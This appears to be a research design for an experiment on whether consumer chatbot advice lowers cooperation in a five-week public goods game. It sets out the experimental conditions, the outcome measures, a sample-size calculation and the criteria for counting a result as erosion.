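Groups of five could play a public goods game once a week for five weeks and see their group's total each time. Nobody has an adviser in week 1. Researchers then randomly assign each group to one of four conditions for weeks 2 to 4: no adviser, a human adviser for each player, a chatbot for each player, or a chatbot for two of the five players. The chatbot is an ordinary consumer product with no added instructions to take a side. In week 5, everyone plays without an adviser again. Afterwards, players from the groups with no adviser and from those where everyone had a chatbot write advice for newcomers, who play without AI.

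Players guess each other's contributions for money every week. In weeks 1 and 4, they also fill in a contribution table, rate how appropriate different contributions are and play one round with computers. The researchers audit the same chatbot with the same game throughout the study so that they notice if the company changes its model.

The main outcome is the share of players who contribute at least half of their tokens in week 4. If that share is 50% without an adviser, detecting a fall to 45% takes 687 groups per condition. Adjusting for week 1 results can reduce this number. If groups' results in weeks 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0.6, the study needs only 1 − 0.6² = 64% as many groups, or about 440 per condition. That is 2,200 players per condition and 8,800 in all, not counting the human advisers and newcomers.

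The result would count as erosion if the groups with chatbots cooperated less in week 4 than the groups without advisers, and three other conditions held. First, players with chatbots would have to expect less from each other, or see less difference between how appropriate giving and keeping are. Second, their giving to computers could not have fallen as much as their giving to people, since that would suggest they understood the payoffs better. Third, the difference in cooperation would have to remain in week 5 or reappear among the newcomers.

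Comparing groups with chatbots to groups with human advisers would show whether replacing human advisers with chatbots reduces cooperation. This could happen even if groups with chatbots cooperated as much as groups with no adviser, because human advisers might raise cooperation above that level.

A result that is not statistically significant would not by itself be evidence against erosion. With this many groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would rule out a fall of 5 points, at least over three weeks of advice. An estimated fall of 2 points would be consistent with anything from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.5, and the researchers would need more groups. If cooperation fell clearly in week 4 but recovered fully in week 5, and the newcomers cooperated as much as those who followed groups without advisers, people would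 have been following the chatbot's advice only while they had it.
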